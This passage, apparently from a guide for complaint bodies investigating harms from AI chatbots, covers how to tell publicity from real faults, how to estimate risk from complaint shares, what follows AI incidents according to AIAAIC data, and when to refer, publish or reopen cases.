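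The dates of the chats usually help to show whether publicity or a new fault caused a rise in complaints. A newspaper story prompts complaints about chats from any time in the past year, while a faulty update leads to complaints about chats that began on or after a particular day. If complaints about other chatbots rose by a similar amount in the same month, publicity is the more likely explanation. The investigator should compare the replies in the logs rather than the complainants' descriptions, because people who have read the same article may borrow its phrases. Sometimes both explanations are true, since a real fault can lead to the newspaper story.

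A popular product also attracts more complaints than an obscure one. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore estimates how many people are exposed to a system separately from how much harm it does. To estimate exposure, the complaint body needs usage figures from the provider.

Dai and colleagues show how to use complaints to estimate whether one group of users faces a higher risk of harm. Suppose 20 per cent of a chatbot's users had an experimental prompt, but they made 35 per cent of the complaints, 1.75 times their share of users. These users might also be more likely to complain about a harmful reply. If they made at most 1.25 times as many complaints per harmful reply as the average user, their risk of getting a harmful reply was at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, times the average. The calculation needs far more than seven complaints, because with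 only seven, one person could change the share by 14 percentage points.

Even a convincing cluster of complaints is only a reason to investigate. The next step is to ask the provider what it changed and to replay the conversations with and without that change.

### What usually follows an AI harm

Companies are much more likely to make a statement after an AI harm than to compensate anyone. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a public record of AI controversies kept by volunteers.

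| What followed | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Legal action | 176 | 17% |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11% |
| Penalty, such as a fine or dismissal | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the AI's design | 112 | 11% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4% |

Regulators and other government bodies took part in 220 of the 357 investigations, the media in 77 and AI companies in 72. In one of the compensation cases, a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 because its autocomplete suggestions had damaged his reputation. The case is a useful comparison for Holmen's, but it differs in that strangers could see Google's suggestions.

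The true share of people harmed by AI who get an investigation is probably much lower than the third in these figures, because the repository relies mainly on news reports and so favours prominent cases. It also misses private refunds and quiet fixes, so compensation and design changes may be more common than the table suggests. Xiao and colleagues used an AI model to classify the incidents, and it was right about actions 87 per cent of the time in a sample checked by people. At that error rate, a count as low as 65 could be much too high or too low.

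Measured response rates also depend on what counts as a response. Xiao and colleagues counted denials and excuses as public statements. The AI Incident Database counts only direct acknowledgements, and Richards and colleagues found that 5.8 per cent of new incidents had one.

### Referring, publishing and reopening

A complaint body should refer a case to a regulator when the case needs a remedy that the body has no power to order. If people could die or be seriously injured, it should refer the case immediately. In the warfarin case, the log and the pharmacist's opinion would justify a referral before the replay was complete. For less serious faults, the body can first ask the provider to fix the problem for everyone, then refer the case if the provider refuses or similar complaints keep arriving.

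The referral should separate what the investigator has established from what she suspects. It should give the model version, the dates, the wording and the number of similar complaints, and leave out names unless the complainants agree. The regulator may have no other source for this information, because rules requiring companies to report AI incidents are still narrow and fragmented.

Publishing a decision helps other complainants recognise the same fault and shows companies what evidence to keep. Publication is most useful when the decision settles a new question, such as whether a "completed" label proves that a user approved a purchase. The published version should give the product, the model version and the date of the chat, but leave out instructions for getting round a safeguard and details that identify the complainant. A decision about someone in Holmen's position needs particular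 care, because even stating clearly that he is innocent repeats the accusation. The body should record the publication date, since complaints may rise afterwards.

When a provider admits a fault, the body should search its closed cases for complaints involving the same product and dates. Suppose the body rejected the complaint about GPT-4o's advice to resign because it had unknowingly replayed the conversation on the wrong version. If OpenAI later reveals the change of version, the body should reopen the case. It need not reopen a complaint that failed for an unrelated reason, such as proof that the user had resigned before opening the chat.

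The body should contact these people itself, because they may have as little chance of discovering the system's faults on their own as the subpostmasters convicted on Horizon evidence did. It should send the provider a new preservation request the same day. If a scheme's rules don't allow it to reopen a final decision, the body can tell the complainant about any right to go to court and ask the provider to settle voluntarily.

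### Harm spread thinly over many people

Critics can argue that complaint schemes do little about small harms to many people. Suppose a fault makes an AI travel agent add a £3 seat charge to 200,000 bookings. Users lose £600,000 in total, but if only one in 10,000 complains, the ombudsman gets 20 cases and orders £60 in refunds. Even with a fee of £680 per case, the provider pays less than £14,000, which gives it little financial reason to look for the other 199,980 customers.

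The objection is right about the awards, but complaints can also reveal a repeated fault. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports help discover harms, and that combining them makes it possible to act. Twenty complaints about the same £3 charge would be enough to identify the fault, and a regulator or a group lawsuit could then seek repayment for everyone affected.

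Complaints can't reveal a harm that nobody notices, such as a small racial bias in how a model scores CVs, so somebody has to test the model without waiting for a complaint.
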